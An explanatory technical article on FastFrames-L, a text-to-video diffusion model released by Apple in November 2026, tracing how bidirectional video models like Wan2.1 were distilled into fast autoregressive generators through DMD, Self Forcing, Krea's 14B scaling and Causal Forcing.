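# FastFrames-L, Apple's text-to-video model released on Hugging Face in November 2026

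## What FastFrames-L is and how a text-to-video model works

FastFrames-L is an AI model that turns a written description into video. Apple released it on 18 November 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Chinese portal NetEase reported the release that day in *苹果开源两大视频生成模型* (2026) ("Apple open-sources two video generation models"). The model has 14 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and makes 480p video (832 × 480 pixels). Apple also released the code, a paper and a smaller model, FastFrames-S, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The licence allows only non-commercial research.

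The project aims for a short delay between an input and the resulting picture. The intended uses are games, simulated worlds and robots that predict what will happen next, all of which need video that reacts to input. *FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people began to notice a delay at roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds, and sets a limit of 50. FastFrames-L meets that limit, with a delay of 45 milliseconds, but only when eight B200s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, work on the same video at once. On a single B200 the delay is 158 milliseconds, about three times the limit.

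Apple's team started from Wan2.1, an open video model from Alibaba, so most of the machinery inside FastFrames-L is Wan2.1's.

### Making video out of noise

FastFrames-L is a diffusion model, so it makes a video by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in steps. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that the forward process, which is fixed rather than learned, mixes more and more noise into a real example until almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network then learns the reverse process. After training, the network can start from random noise, rather than a real video with noise added, and produce a new video.

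Alibaba's researchers used a variant with unusually simple mathematics, flow matching, which they describe in *Wan* (2025). Let x₁ be a clean training video and x₀ a block of random numbers of the same shape. For any time t between 0 and 1 they form the mixture

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

The mixture is pure noise (x₀) at t = 0 and the clean video (x₁) at t = 1. (Chou and colleagues use the reverse convention, with the clean video at t = 0.) As t grows, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to video, with velocity v = x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture, the time and the text prompt, and predicts v. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error between the predicted and true velocities.

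For example, suppose a single number has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. A network that predicts this velocity correctly can go from t = 0.25 to the clean value at t = 1 in one step: −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

One step is not enough because many different clean videos could have produced the same noisy mixture. The guess with the lowest squared error is the average of those videos, which is a blur when the input is pure noise. The usual remedy is to move only a little way along the predicted direction, run the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeat. Coarse structure appears before detail, an order that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats as characteristic of diffusion.

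Each of these denoising steps is a full pass through the large network, so the number of steps largely determines how much computation a video takes. *AR-Edit* (Margaryan, Bammey et al., 2026) gives about 50 as the usual number for a model such as Wan2.1. FastFrames-L takes two for each piece of video because of distillation, in which a fast student model learns to reproduce a slower teacher model's output.

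### From 81 frames to 21 latent frames

An 81-frame clip lasts about five seconds. If each frame is 480 pixels high and 832 wide, it has 399,360 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the clip contains about 97 million numbers. Removing noise from all of them directly, over many passes, would take a great deal of computation.

Wan2.1 therefore works on a compressed version of the video, made by a variational autoencoder, or VAE. The VAE consists of two networks that Alibaba trained together. The encoder shrinks a video, and the decoder turns the small version back into something close to the original. The encoder divides height and width by eight and merges every four consecutive frames into one. It compresses the first frame of the clip only in space, so that the same network can handle still images. The compressed grid has fewer positions, but each holds 16 numbers, compared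 with three for a pixel.

For the example clip, this gives 21 latent frames, one for the first frame and 20 for the remaining 80. Each latent frame is a grid of 60 by 104 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. That makes about 2.1 million numbers in total, roughly 1/46 as many as in the original clip.

A text-to-video model does its denoising entirely in this latent space. During training, the encoder turns real videos into latent frames. When a user types a prompt, there is no video to encode, so the model starts from random latent numbers and denoises them, and the VAE decoder then turns the result into video. Wan2.1's decoder is causal in time, meaning that later frames don't affect earlier ones. It can therefore decode each latent frame as soon as that frame is ready, using a few stored features from the frames before. Alibaba said it chose this design for coherent video and modest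 memory use, but the design also suits a model that has to respond quickly and show frames as it generates them.

FastFrames-L keeps the latent frames but replaces the VAE decoder with a pixel decoder. Apple's team trained this small network, which takes the denoising network's output as input and is far faster than the VAE decoder.

### Tokens and attention

The denoising network is a diffusion transformer, or DiT. Like the transformers behind chatbots, it processes a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. A token in Wan2.1 represents a patch of a latent frame, two positions high and two wide, rather than a piece of a word. A latent frame of 60 by 104 positions becomes a grid of 30 by 52 tokens, or 1,560 tokens, so 21 latent frames become 32,760.

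| Form of the example clip | Frames | Grid per frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | 81 | 480 × 832 pixels | 97.0 million numbers |
| Latent frames | 21 | 60 × 104 positions | 2.1 million numbers |
| DiT tokens | 21 | 30 × 52 tokens | 32,760 tokens |

Each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, and the final layer of Apple's pixel decoder expands it into a patch of colour with those dimensions. Twenty-one latent frames therefore produce 84 video frames. Because the first latent frame represents a single picture, the decoder discards the first three video frames, leaving 81.

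The DiT passes the tokens through a stack of similar blocks, 30 of them in the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. Inside each block the tokens exchange information by self-attention. The block computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value flows into the token that issued the query. In symbols,

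Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) · V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that add up to one. M is a mask, which can rule out chosen pairs. Margaryan and colleagues describe the division of labour neatly: queries and keys determine where a token draws its information from, and values determine what it receives.

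If the prompt asks for a girl playing the violin, a token that covers the tip of the bow can draw on tokens that cover the girl's hand and on tokens that cover the bow in other frames. This is how the model can keep the bow in one piece and move it plausibly. A text encoder, a language network called umT5, converts the prompt into up to 512 text tokens, which the video tokens also query in every block (cross-attention).

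The computation needed for self-attention grows quickly with the number of tokens, because it compares every token with every other. For the example clip, one set of comparisons contains 32,760 × 32,760, or about 1.07 billion, and each block runs several sets in parallel on every pass.

### Whole clips and single pieces

Wan2.1 is bidirectional, meaning that its attention mask lets tokens in each latent frame attend to tokens in every other frame, including later ones. The DiT denoises all 21 latent frames together, and all of them stay noisy until the final step. This helps quality because the start of a movement can take account of its end. However, *Future Forcing* (2026) points out that nothing can be decoded until the whole clip has been denoised, which rules out streaming. A user who wanted to change the camera angle two seconds in would have to wait for the whole clip and then generate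 another.

An autoregressive model generates the video in order. It finishes one chunk, then makes the next with the finished ones as context. If z¹ to z²¹ are the chunks of the example clip, the model treats the probability of the whole video as a product:

p(z¹, …, z²¹) = p(z¹) · p(z² | z¹) · … · p(z²¹ | z¹, …, z²⁰)

Each factor is a separate small diffusion problem, in which the DiT turns fresh noise into one chunk. The mask M is now minus infinity wherever a token would attend to a later chunk, so the softmax gives that later token a weight of zero.

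Generating chunks in order lets a user give new input while the video is being made. *EditStream* (2026) writes the factor for chunk k with an extra term for the conditions supplied up to that point, such as a new prompt or a camera movement. An instruction that arrives after chunk 8 can affect chunk 9 without changing the first eight. The drawback is that the model can't use later chunks when it generates an earlier one, and it can't go back to repair an early frame that fits badly with a later one.

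Smaller chunks are ready sooner, but Chou and colleagues note that larger ones, such as the three latent frames of an earlier model named Self-Forcing, behave more like bidirectional generation and are easier to train. FastFrames-L uses the smallest possible chunk, one latent frame, so the example clip takes 21 turns.

To make latent frame 21, the DiT needs the keys and values of the 20 frames before it. Recomputing them for each new frame would mean running all the old tokens through the network again. With causal masking, earlier tokens never attend to later ones, so their keys and values don't change when a new frame arrives. The model can therefore store them once, in a KV cache, and reuse them. It then computes queries only for the new frame's 1,560 tokens. When the cache is full, at 32,760 tokens, these queries need about 51 million comparisons in each block on each pass, one twenty-first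 as many as with bidirectional attention.

Every block has its own cache, and on long videos the caches would fill the GPU's memory if they kept growing. Models of this family therefore keep only a sliding window of recent frames, plus a few tokens from the start of the video as a fixed reference, called the attention sink. The model can no longer access anything that has left the window, unless the frames still in it show it.

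In a diffusion model, the keys and values of a new frame are also computed from noisy input, because even the last denoising pass of the DiT starts from a frame that still contains noise. Margaryan and colleagues measured the effect of noise in a fast autoregressive descendant of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. They compared keys and values computed from noisy video with those computed from the clean version, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Keys scored 0.73 on average and values 0.30. The study was about video editing, and its averages include noise levels higher than that of a last denoising pass. Still, the result suggests that with a cache filled from noisy frames, later tokens would attend to roughly the right places but retrieve the wrong content. Earlier models clean the cache with an extra DiT pass for every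 chunk, while FastFrames-L uses a much smaller KV refinement network.

In each turn, FastFrames-L draws random numbers for one latent frame and passes them through the DiT twice, with the cache as context. The pixel decoder turns the result into four video frames, and the KV refinement network corrects the new cache entries before the next turn. The example clip takes 42 denoising passes over 1,560 tokens each, compared with 50 passes over 32,760 tokens each for a 50-step bidirectional model.

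### Latency, frames per second and responses per second

Makers of fast video models usually advertise frames per second (FPS), which is the number of frames produced divided by the time taken. Chou and colleagues object that FPS doesn't measure the delay a person controlling the video would notice. In their example, a model that generates 30 frames as a single batch in one second reaches 30 FPS, as smooth as ordinary television, but the user waits a full second before anything on the screen responds.

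They measure latency instead, which they define as the time from the arrival of a new input, such as a steering command, to the presentation of the first video frame that shows its effect. Everything in between counts, including cache updates and the conversion to pixels. From this they derive responses per second, or RPS:

RPS = 1,000 / latency in milliseconds

The 50-millisecond limit corresponds to 20 responses per second (RPS). The example model reaches 1 RPS. A chunk counts as one response however many frames it contains, so putting more frames in each chunk doesn't raise a model's RPS. For a bidirectional model, the response is the complete clip.

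In the paper, "per-frame latency" refers to latent frames. Each response from FastFrames-L contains four video frames, so its FPS is four times its RPS. On eight B200s, the latency is 45 milliseconds, which gives 22 RPS and about 89 FPS. On one B200, it is 158 milliseconds, which gives 6.3 RPS and about 25 FPS, slightly more than the 24 FPS of cinema film. A single GPU therefore generates video in real time by the usual measure, but falls well short by the one Apple's team chose.

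FastFrames-L accepts a text prompt but has no steering control, so Chou and colleagues treat the frame just generated as the "input" for the next. The 45 milliseconds are the time for one complete turn, which they measured after a warm-up and with the cache full. Early turns are faster because they have fewer stored tokens to read. Self-Forcing's developers averaged over a whole sequence, including these faster turns, so their published latency is not directly comparable with Apple's.

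## 2025: Turning a whole-clip model into one that generates piece by piece

Apple's team started from Wan2.1-14B, which Alibaba released in early 2025. At release, the model needed about 30 minutes to make a video on one high-end GPU. By October 2025, the company Krea had a version that showed its first frames after about a second. A small group of researchers, most of them at MIT and Adobe, developed the main methods behind that change, and FastFrames-L still depends on those methods.

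### The whole-clip model

In *Wan*, Alibaba's researchers only outline their training data. They gathered billions of images and videos, on the order of a trillion tokens, from "internal copyrighted sources" and publicly accessible ones. Automatic filters removed about half of the initial collection for faults such as blur, overexposure, too much on-screen text or sexual content. One classifier screened for AI-generated images, because the team had found that even a share below 10% could noticeably harm the model. Another Alibaba model then wrote detailed captions for the images and videos.

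The team first trained the DiT on small still images, because long video sequences would have slowed training and filled the GPUs' memory. After that, they added five-second clips, at 192 pixels, then 480, then 720. Finally, they trained it on millions of images and videos selected for picture quality and motion.

The finished model scored 86.22% on VBench, an automatic benchmark that rates generated video for quality and agreement with the prompt. OpenAI's Sora scored 84.28% at the time. Alibaba published the code and weights for the whole series, including the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which scored 83.96% and ran in about 8 gigabytes of GPU memory. Many of the later experiments used this small model.

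Neither model could output any frames until it had finished the whole clip. Each of the 50 or so denoising steps normally takes two passes through the DiT, one with the prompt and one without. Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which makes the video follow the prompt more closely. Generating a clip therefore takes about 100 passes over all its tokens.

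Alibaba built a streaming version that kept a queue of latent frames, clean at the front and increasingly noisy towards the back. Each time the front frame was ready, the program removed it and added fresh noise at the back. With only four denoising steps, this version reached 8 to 16 FPS. But when a new instruction arrives, the queue already contains partly denoised future frames. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Self Forcing* that this commits the model too early and weakens the effect of a user's input on the next frames. A properly autoregressive model starts each chunk from pure noise after the instruction arrives.

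### Changing the attention mask

The most direct way to get such a model is to change the attention mask of a bidirectional one and train it a little more. Number the latent frames from 0 and let k be the number in a chunk. A token in frame i may attend to a token in frame j only if

⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With three latent frames per chunk, frame 4 can use frames 0 to 5, including the later frame in its own chunk, but nothing from frame 6 on.

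The layers keep their shape, so the pretrained parameters still fit. During training, the mask lets the model process all chunks of a video in parallel. During generation it needs no mask, because the KV cache contains only past chunks.

In *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this with their own ten-second video model, similar in design to the open model CogVideoX. They added the mask and continued training with the ordinary denoising loss. The score for frame quality fell from 62.7 to 60.1, and the picture deteriorated quickly as the video went on. The model also needed as many denoising steps as before, so they turned to distillation to fix both problems.

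### Distribution matching distillation

Many earlier distillation methods trained the student to reproduce the teacher's result for each block of random numbers. That mapping is hard to learn, and students usually came out worse than their teachers. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023) loosened this requirement in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*. Their student can turn the same block of random numbers into a different image from the teacher's, as long as its images as a group are distributed like the teacher's. Tianwei Yin of MIT is the first author of this paper, its 2024 sequel and the video paper above.

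The method, DMD for short, minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p_fake ‖ p_real) = average over x from p_fake of [log p_fake(x) − log p_real(x)]

Here p_fake is the distribution of the student's outputs, and p_real is that of the data on which the teacher trained. Nobody can compute either probability for an image or a video. However, training needs only the gradient, and the gradient depends on a more accessible quantity, the score. The score s(x) is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, so it points in the direction in which x would become more probable. A diffusion model supplies it almost for free. If xₜ is a noisy sample and μ(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the clean version, then

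s(xₜ, t) = −(xₜ − αₜ · μ(xₜ, t)) / σₜ²

where αₜ and σₜ are the amounts of clean signal and noise in the mixture (t and 1 − t in Wan2.1's convention).

DMD uses three networks, which in the original method all start as copies of the teacher. The student G is the one that people will eventually run. The real-score network stays frozen. The fake-score network keeps learning, and its task is to model whatever the student currently produces. One round of training goes as follows:

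1. The student turns random noise into a finished sample x.
2. The training program adds a random amount of noise to x, which gives xₜ. Without the added noise, the student's outputs and the real data might not overlap at all, and the real score would be useless on the student's samples.
3. Both score networks denoise the same xₜ.
4. The program adjusts the student's parameters θ by a small step against the gradient given below.
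5. The fake-score network trains on the student's outputs with the ordinary denoising loss, so that it keeps up with the student.

The gradient is

∇KL ≈ average of [wₜ · αₜ · (s_fake(xₜ, t) − s_real(xₜ, t)) · dG/dθ]

The weight wₜ evens out the size of the corrections across noise levels, and dG/dθ relates a change in the parameters to a change in the output. Because the step goes against the gradient, the sample moves in the direction s_real − s_fake. Putting in the formula for the score, the noisy sample itself cancels out:

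s_real − s_fake = αₜ · (μ_real − μ_fake) / σₜ²

The correction is proportional to the difference between the teacher's cleaned-up version of a noisy sample and the version produced from the same sample by the network that models the student.

An example in which each sample is a single number shows why both scores are necessary. Suppose the real values, after the added noise, follow a bell curve with an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25. The student's values have the same average but are too much alike, with a variance of only 0.04. For a sample at 0.9, the real score is −0.1/0.25 = −0.4 and the fake score is −0.1/0.04 = −2.5. Subtracting the fake score from the real score gives +2.1, which pushes the sample away from the average and widens the student's range. The real score alone would pull the sample back towards 0.8, and eventually every sample would land there. Once the two distributions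 match, the scores cancel and the student stops changing.

A known weakness of the method is that it barely penalizes the student for never making a certain kind of video, because the KL divergence is averaged over the student's own samples. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) describes the effect in few-step students, which can lower their loss by turning different blocks of noise into a narrower set of typical images. The original DMD counteracted this with an additional loss that compared the student's outputs with stored outputs of the teacher. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that making those stored outputs for a large image model and 12 million prompts would have taken about 700 days on one A100 GPU.

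That 2024 paper dropped the additional loss. At first the brightness of the student's images fluctuated because the fake-score network lagged behind the student. Updating that network five times for every student update fixed this. The new version also allowed several denoising steps instead of one. The student makes a clean estimate, the program adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and the student cleans the result again. Earlier methods had trained the later steps on real images with noise added. Yin and colleagues instead used the student's own half-finished images, the only kind it would get in use, and this improved the results. The same choice arises in training video models, where the past frames can be real or generated by the model.

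### A causal student with a bidirectional teacher

DMD evaluates only finished samples, so the teacher and the student don't need the same attention mask. Yin and colleagues used this in December 2024 for their video model, CausVid. Its bidirectional teacher scores the whole clip, including how well the beginning fits the end, while the student has to generate the frames in order.

Starting with DMD was unstable because the student had just lost access to later frames. The team therefore had the teacher generate 1,000 videos and recorded the path of each from noise to finished clip. They trained the student on these paths for 3,000 iterations to predict the finished clip directly from a noisy point. This step is called ODE initialisation, after the ordinary differential equation that the path solves. The team then ran 6,000 iterations of DMD. All the training took about two days on 64 H100s,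 an older Nvidia data-centre GPU.

CausVid needed four denoising steps per chunk, while its teacher needed 50 for the whole clip. On one H100, the wait for the first frames of a ten-second video at 640 × 352 pixels fell from 219 seconds to 1.3, and the generation rate rose from 0.6 to 9.4 FPS. The student also scored higher than the teacher on frame quality, 64.4 to 62.7. With a causal teacher, the same student scored only 61.7 and inherited that teacher's tendency to get worse over time.

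CausVid also ranked first on VBench's list for long videos, with a score of 84.27. In a comparison by human raters, it did about as well as its teacher, but the test used 29 prompts with three ratings each, so it could have detected only a large difference. The authors reported more flicker and less variety than in the teacher's videos, and slight overexposure in a 14-minute example. Each chunk had five latent frames, and the decoder could not show any of them until all five were ready, which set a minimum latency.

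### Training on the student's own past

The overexposure came from the training method. CausVid's student model trained on real videos with a different amount of noise on each chunk, so it learned to continue from earlier chunks that were noisy but otherwise correct. In use, it continues from chunks it generated itself, which contain its own characteristic mistakes.

The mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, also affected the two standard ways of training autoregressive video models without distillation. Teacher Forcing gives the model clean real frames as its past, and Diffusion Forcing gives it noisy real frames. Neither method shows the model its own flawed frames, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. If one chunk comes out slightly too colourful, the model treats the strong colours as part of the scene, carries them into the next chunk and adds a new error. Suppose, for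 illustration, that each chunk raises the saturation by 2%. After seven chunks the colours are 15% too strong, and after 21 chunks 52%. A model with smaller chunks needs more of them for the same clip, so it can accumulate more error.

Huang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on CausVid, published their answer in June 2025. They argued that CausVid's DMD loss had been matching the wrong distribution, since the videos it scored were not the kind the student would produce in use. With Self Forcing, the student generates a complete clip during training exactly as it will later. It starts each chunk from noise and denoises it with the KV cache of its own earlier chunks. An extra DiT pass on the finished chunk then puts clean keys and values into the cache. At the end, DMD scores the entire clip. If p_θ is the student's distribution over whole videos of N chunks, the quantity to minimise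 is now

KL(p_θ(z¹, …, zᴺ) ‖ p_data(z¹, …, zᴺ))

whereas Teacher Forcing compares one chunk at a time and averages over real pasts. As *Rolling Forcing* (2025) points out, DMD is what makes this practical, because its loss doesn't require a real video to compare with. The student needs only text prompts.

Computing gradients through every step of every chunk would have taken too much memory. So in each round, the program stops the denoising at a randomly chosen step, treats the result as finished and computes gradients only through that last pass. The student learns to handle flawed earlier chunks, but because no gradient flows back through the cache, training can't use a fault in chunk 7 to correct the generation of chunk 2, even if the fault began there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit what the model learns about long stretches of video.

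Training with DMD converged in about an hour and a half on 64 H100s, even though the model generates clips in order during training. The model still processes the tokens within each chunk in parallel, and the program can use faster attention code because it doesn't need a special mask.

For the experiments the team started from the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, with the 14-billion-parameter model as the real-score network, and trained every method under the same conditions. These are the total VBench scores for two chunk sizes:

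| Training method | Denoising steps | Three latent frames per chunk | One latent frame per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher Forcing | 50 | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 50 | 82.95 | 77.24 |
| Teacher Forcing with DMD | 4 | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Diffusion Forcing with DMD (essentially CausVid) | 4 | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| Self Forcing with DMD | 4 | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The right-hand column matters most for FastFrames-L, which makes one latent frame at a time. Every older method lost between two and six points when the chunks shrank, while Self Forcing lost almost nothing. This fits well with the explanation that errors accumulate. With single-frame chunks, the videos had more movement but also flickered more and had less stable backgrounds, differences that the average doesn't show.

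Wan2.1 scored 84.26 in the same tests, so the student matched the bidirectional model it came from. In a separate comparison using 1,003 prompts, with one rater per prompt, people preferred Self Forcing to every other model tested, including Wan2.1. On one H100, the version with three latent frames per chunk ran at 17 FPS with a latency of 0.69 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for Wan2.1. Single-frame chunks reduced the latency to 0.45 seconds but also slowed generation to 8.9 FPS. That latency was the best of its day but still nine times Apple's later limit of 50 milliseconds.

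Removing the mismatch may account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. *PhysStream* (2026), a paper on video with controlled physical motion, compares the three approaches using the same starting model and the same amount of computation. Teacher Forcing scored best on five of eight measures, and Self Forcing's score for photometric consistency was 75.4 against 81.7. The Self Forcing student in that test had only four denoising steps and received fewer control signals, so the result may reflect quality lost in distillation more than a flaw in Self Forcing itself. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites colour shifts and blur in models that had no mismatch left, which suggests at least one other cause.

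Self Forcing also had trouble beyond the five seconds it was trained to generate. When the cache was full and the program dropped the oldest entries, the picture flickered badly, because the student had never been trained without the clip's first latent frame, which is unusual in that it represents a single picture. Hiding the first chunk in training while the student denoised the last one reduced the flicker, but quality still declined in videos much longer than the training clips.

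### The same method at 14 billion parameters

Fast models of this kind were small until Krea, which makes AI tools for creative work, scaled Self Forcing up to Wan2.1-14B. It used the larger model because those based on the 1.3-billion-parameter version struggled with complex movement and fine detail (Millon, 2025, *Krea Realtime 14B*). Krea released its model on 20 October 2025, a little over a year before FastFrames-L.

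Krea trained its model in three stages, starting from an open version of Wan2.1-14B that other developers had already distilled from about 30 steps to four, still with bidirectional attention. Krea then added the causal mask and trained the model on the original teacher's recorded paths for 3,000 steps on 128 H100s. The last stage, Self Forcing with DMD, required holding four 14-billion-parameter networks in memory at once: the student, a running average of the student and the two score networks. The KV cache took up to another 25 gigabytes on each GPU. A direct copy of the small model's training code ran out of memory even when spread over 64 H100s. Krea got around this partly by deleting each chunk's keys and values as soon as the gradient computation had passed it.

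The finished model used four denoising steps per chunk and ran at 11 FPS on a single B200. The first frames appeared after about a second. Millon's training example has seven chunks of three latent frames each. A chunk of that size contains 12 video frames, which take about 1.1 seconds to generate at 11 FPS, so by Apple's measure the model responded roughly once per second. Users could change the prompt while the video ran.

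Errors built up in long videos, as they had in the smaller models, and Millon traced part of the problem to the KV cache. A frame's keys and values contain traces of the frames it attended to, so dropping an old frame from the cache doesn't remove its influence. Krea therefore recomputed the keys and values of the remaining frames from their latents every time an old one left. With three frames in the window, this doubles the number of attention comparisons in the cache update, and it prevents the use of the fastest attention code. Krea kept the method because it found nothing that worked with less computation. The team also shortened the window to three latent frames, less than a second of video at Wan2.1's usual 16 FPS. That made the model faster and slowed the build-up of errors, but it also made movement simpler.

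With a single prompt, motion tended to become repetitive. When the prompt changed drastically, for instance from "a woman" to "a bird", the model often kept generating a woman. It also handled complex camera movements poorly, which Millon attributes to DMD's tendency to drop less common outputs. Versions saved early in the last stage produced much freer camera movement, but with many visible defects.

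In 2026, newer methods replaced earlier ones. Causal Forcing changed how the student learns to work causally before DMD begins, and its successor, Causal Forcing++, needed only two denoising steps for a single latent frame. Chou and colleagues call Causal Forcing++ the fastest model of its kind before their own.

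## 2026: The training recipe behind FastFrames-L

Apple took the training recipe for FastFrames-L from researchers at Tsinghua University and ShengShu, a Chinese company that makes video models. They published Causal Forcing in February 2026 and Causal Forcing++ in May.

### Why Self Forcing's student starts out blurred

Self Forcing begins with ODE initialisation, which teaches the student to jump from a noisy point to the finished video, and then improves the student with DMD. In *Causal Forcing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) noticed that the results fell well short of ordinary DMD, in which the student keeps its bidirectional attention, although both methods distil the same model. A causal student has to work with fewer denoising steps and without access to later frames. To separate these two changes, the team gave the causal student the parameters of a bidirectional model that could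 already work in a few steps, so only the lack of later frames remained as an obstacle. After DMD, the videos were still much worse than the bidirectional student's. The team concluded that DMD can't make up for the loss of later frames, so ODE initialisation has to.

It can't do so in Self Forcing, because the recorded paths come from a bidirectional teacher. The student has to predict a clean chunk from its noisy version and the chunks before it, but the teacher produced that clean chunk using the noise in all the chunks, including later ones. Suppose a noisy frame doesn't show whether a dancer's arm is rising or falling. The noise in later frames, which the student never sees, may determine the direction in the teacher's output. The student can then receive practically the same input from two training videos, even though the right answer is a rising arm in one and a falling arm in the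 other.

The loss is again the squared error, so the student learns the average:

G*(zₜᵏ, past) = average of zᵏ, given zₜᵏ and the past

Here zₜᵏ is the noisy chunk, zᵏ is the clean one, and "past" means the chunks before it. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in half of the matching videos and 0.8 in the other half, the student learns to predict 0.5, which matches neither. Across a whole frame, this averaging looks like blur.

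Zhu and colleagues also prove that such a student can't reproduce the distribution of the teacher's videos. The proof compares average squares. In the example, the average square is 0.34 for the true values and 0.25 for the student's, and the 0.09 difference is the variance that averaging removed. Some variance is always lost if later frames have any influence on the teacher's result. Zhu and colleagues call the condition that Self Forcing violates "frame-level injectivity". The name is slightly inaccurate, since the condition only requires each noisy frame, taken with the frames before it, to have a single correct clean version.

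### A teacher that can't see later frames

The remedy is to record the paths from a causal teacher. Its clean frame depends only on information that the student also receives, so there is one right answer to learn. Training now has three stages, which Zhu and colleagues tested on the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1:

1. They added the causal mask and trained the model with Teacher Forcing for 2,000 steps, on 3,000 videos that the original model had generated. The resulting causal model still needs many denoising steps.
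2. This model became the teacher and generated 3,000 paths, each time continuing from clean frames in the dataset. The student trained on the paths for 1,000 steps, with the same clean frames as its past.
3. Self Forcing's DMD stage followed for 750 steps, using text prompts from a public collection, VidProM.

Teacher Forcing doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, but here it only produces a teacher that always continues from clean frames. The DMD stage deals with the student's mistakes. In a direct comparison, Teacher Forcing beat Diffusion Forcing by 3.34 to 1.58 on VisionReward, an automatic score designed to agree with human ratings of video.

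The DMD stage keeps its bidirectional teacher, since DMD compares whole distributions and doesn't need one right answer for each noisy frame. Wang (2026), in *Context-Matched Distillation*, criticises this stage too, because the teacher's correction for a frame can depend on later frames and camera commands that didn't exist when the student generated it. Wang uses a causal teacher for both initialisation and DMD, and reports the best overall scores among autoregressive models and much better adherence to changing camera commands. CausVid's tests had favoured a bidirectional teacher, but the causal teacher in those tests was a weaker model. The problem with later commands matters little for FastFrames-L with a single fixed prompt, but would matter more for a steerable model trained the same way.

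Causal Forcing runs exactly as fast as Self Forcing. It scored 84.04 on VBench, slightly above Self Forcing's 83.74. Many VBench prompts involve little motion, so the team also put together 100 prompts with complex actions. On these, Causal Forcing raised the dynamic degree (the percentage of videos with clear movement) from Self Forcing's 57 to 68. VisionReward rose from 5.82 to 6.33, and its sub-score for following instructions rose from 48 to 56. Ten people also ranked the models' videos for ten prompts. Causal Forcing's average rank was 1.64, ahead of Wan2.1 at 2.29 and Self Forcing at 2.87.

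Another experiment is closer to FastFrames-L because it includes chunks of a single latent frame. The team trained students from both kinds of initialisation on comparable data. With single-frame chunks, Self Forcing's initialisation led to videos with almost no motion, with a dynamic degree of 2, against 64 with the causal teacher. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' results, in which single-frame chunks barely reduced Self Forcing's performance and increased movement. With three-frame chunks, the retrained Self Forcing also did much worse than the published model, with a dynamic degree of 24 instead of 57. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of the causal teacher, and the comparison with the published model is more reliable.

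### Two steps for a single latent frame

In *Causal Forcing++*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to combine single-frame chunks with only one or two denoising steps. Each change makes the other more difficult, because fewer steps leave a larger error in each chunk, and smaller chunks mean that errors build up over more of them.

Recorded paths were also becoming a burden. The teacher took 48 steps to generate each one, the team had to store them all, and any change to the teacher, the data or the chunk size meant recording them again. For 80,000 videos, recording and training took 1,900 gibibytes of storage and about 11,600 GPU-hours on A800s, a version of Nvidia's older A100 for the Chinese market.

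Causal Forcing++ gets rid of the recordings by using consistency distillation, a substitute that the Causal Forcing paper had proposed for future work. All points on a path lead to the same clean frame, so the student should give the same answer from any two neighbouring points. The training program takes a frame from a real video and adds noise to get xₜ. The causal teacher then makes one small step of length Δ towards the clean frame:

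x̂ = xₜ + Δ · v_teacher(xₜ, past, t)

The student predicts the clean frame from both points, and training reduces the difference:

loss = w(t) · ‖G_θ(xₜ, past, t) − G_θ⁻(x̂, past, t + Δ)‖²

The formulas use Wan2.1's convention, with the clean frame at t = 1. G_θ is the student, and w(t) is a weight for each noise level. θ⁻ is a running average of the student's parameters, used as a fixed target.

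Suppose a frame is a single number, with xₜ = 0.20 at t = 0.5. If the teacher's velocity is 1.0 and the step length is 0.02, the teacher moves the point to 0.22. The student predicts a clean value of 0.70 from 0.20, while the student's running average predicts 0.74 from 0.22. Training then moves the student's prediction towards 0.74.

Two predictions could of course agree and both be wrong. What prevents this is the way the student computes its answer:

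G(xₜ, past, t) = xₜ + (1 − t) · v(xₜ, past, t)

At t = 1 the second term vanishes, and the correct answer is the clean frame. From there, each prediction has to agree with the one from a slightly less noisy point, all the way back to pure noise. With the simple solver Zhao and colleagues used, the remaining error of an ideally trained student shrinks in proportion to Δ. The student therefore learns nearly the same mapping as it would from recorded paths, but the teacher takes one step per training example instead of 48. The compute for this stage fell to about 2,900 GPU-hours, with no extra storage.

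The complete recipe consists of 20,000 steps of Teacher Forcing, 5,000 of consistency distillation and 1,000 of DMD, all with 64 examples per step. The first two stages used 80,000 videos from OpenVid, an open dataset, and DMD used VidProM prompts again. Every network had 1.3 billion parameters except the real-score network, which was Wan2.1-14B.

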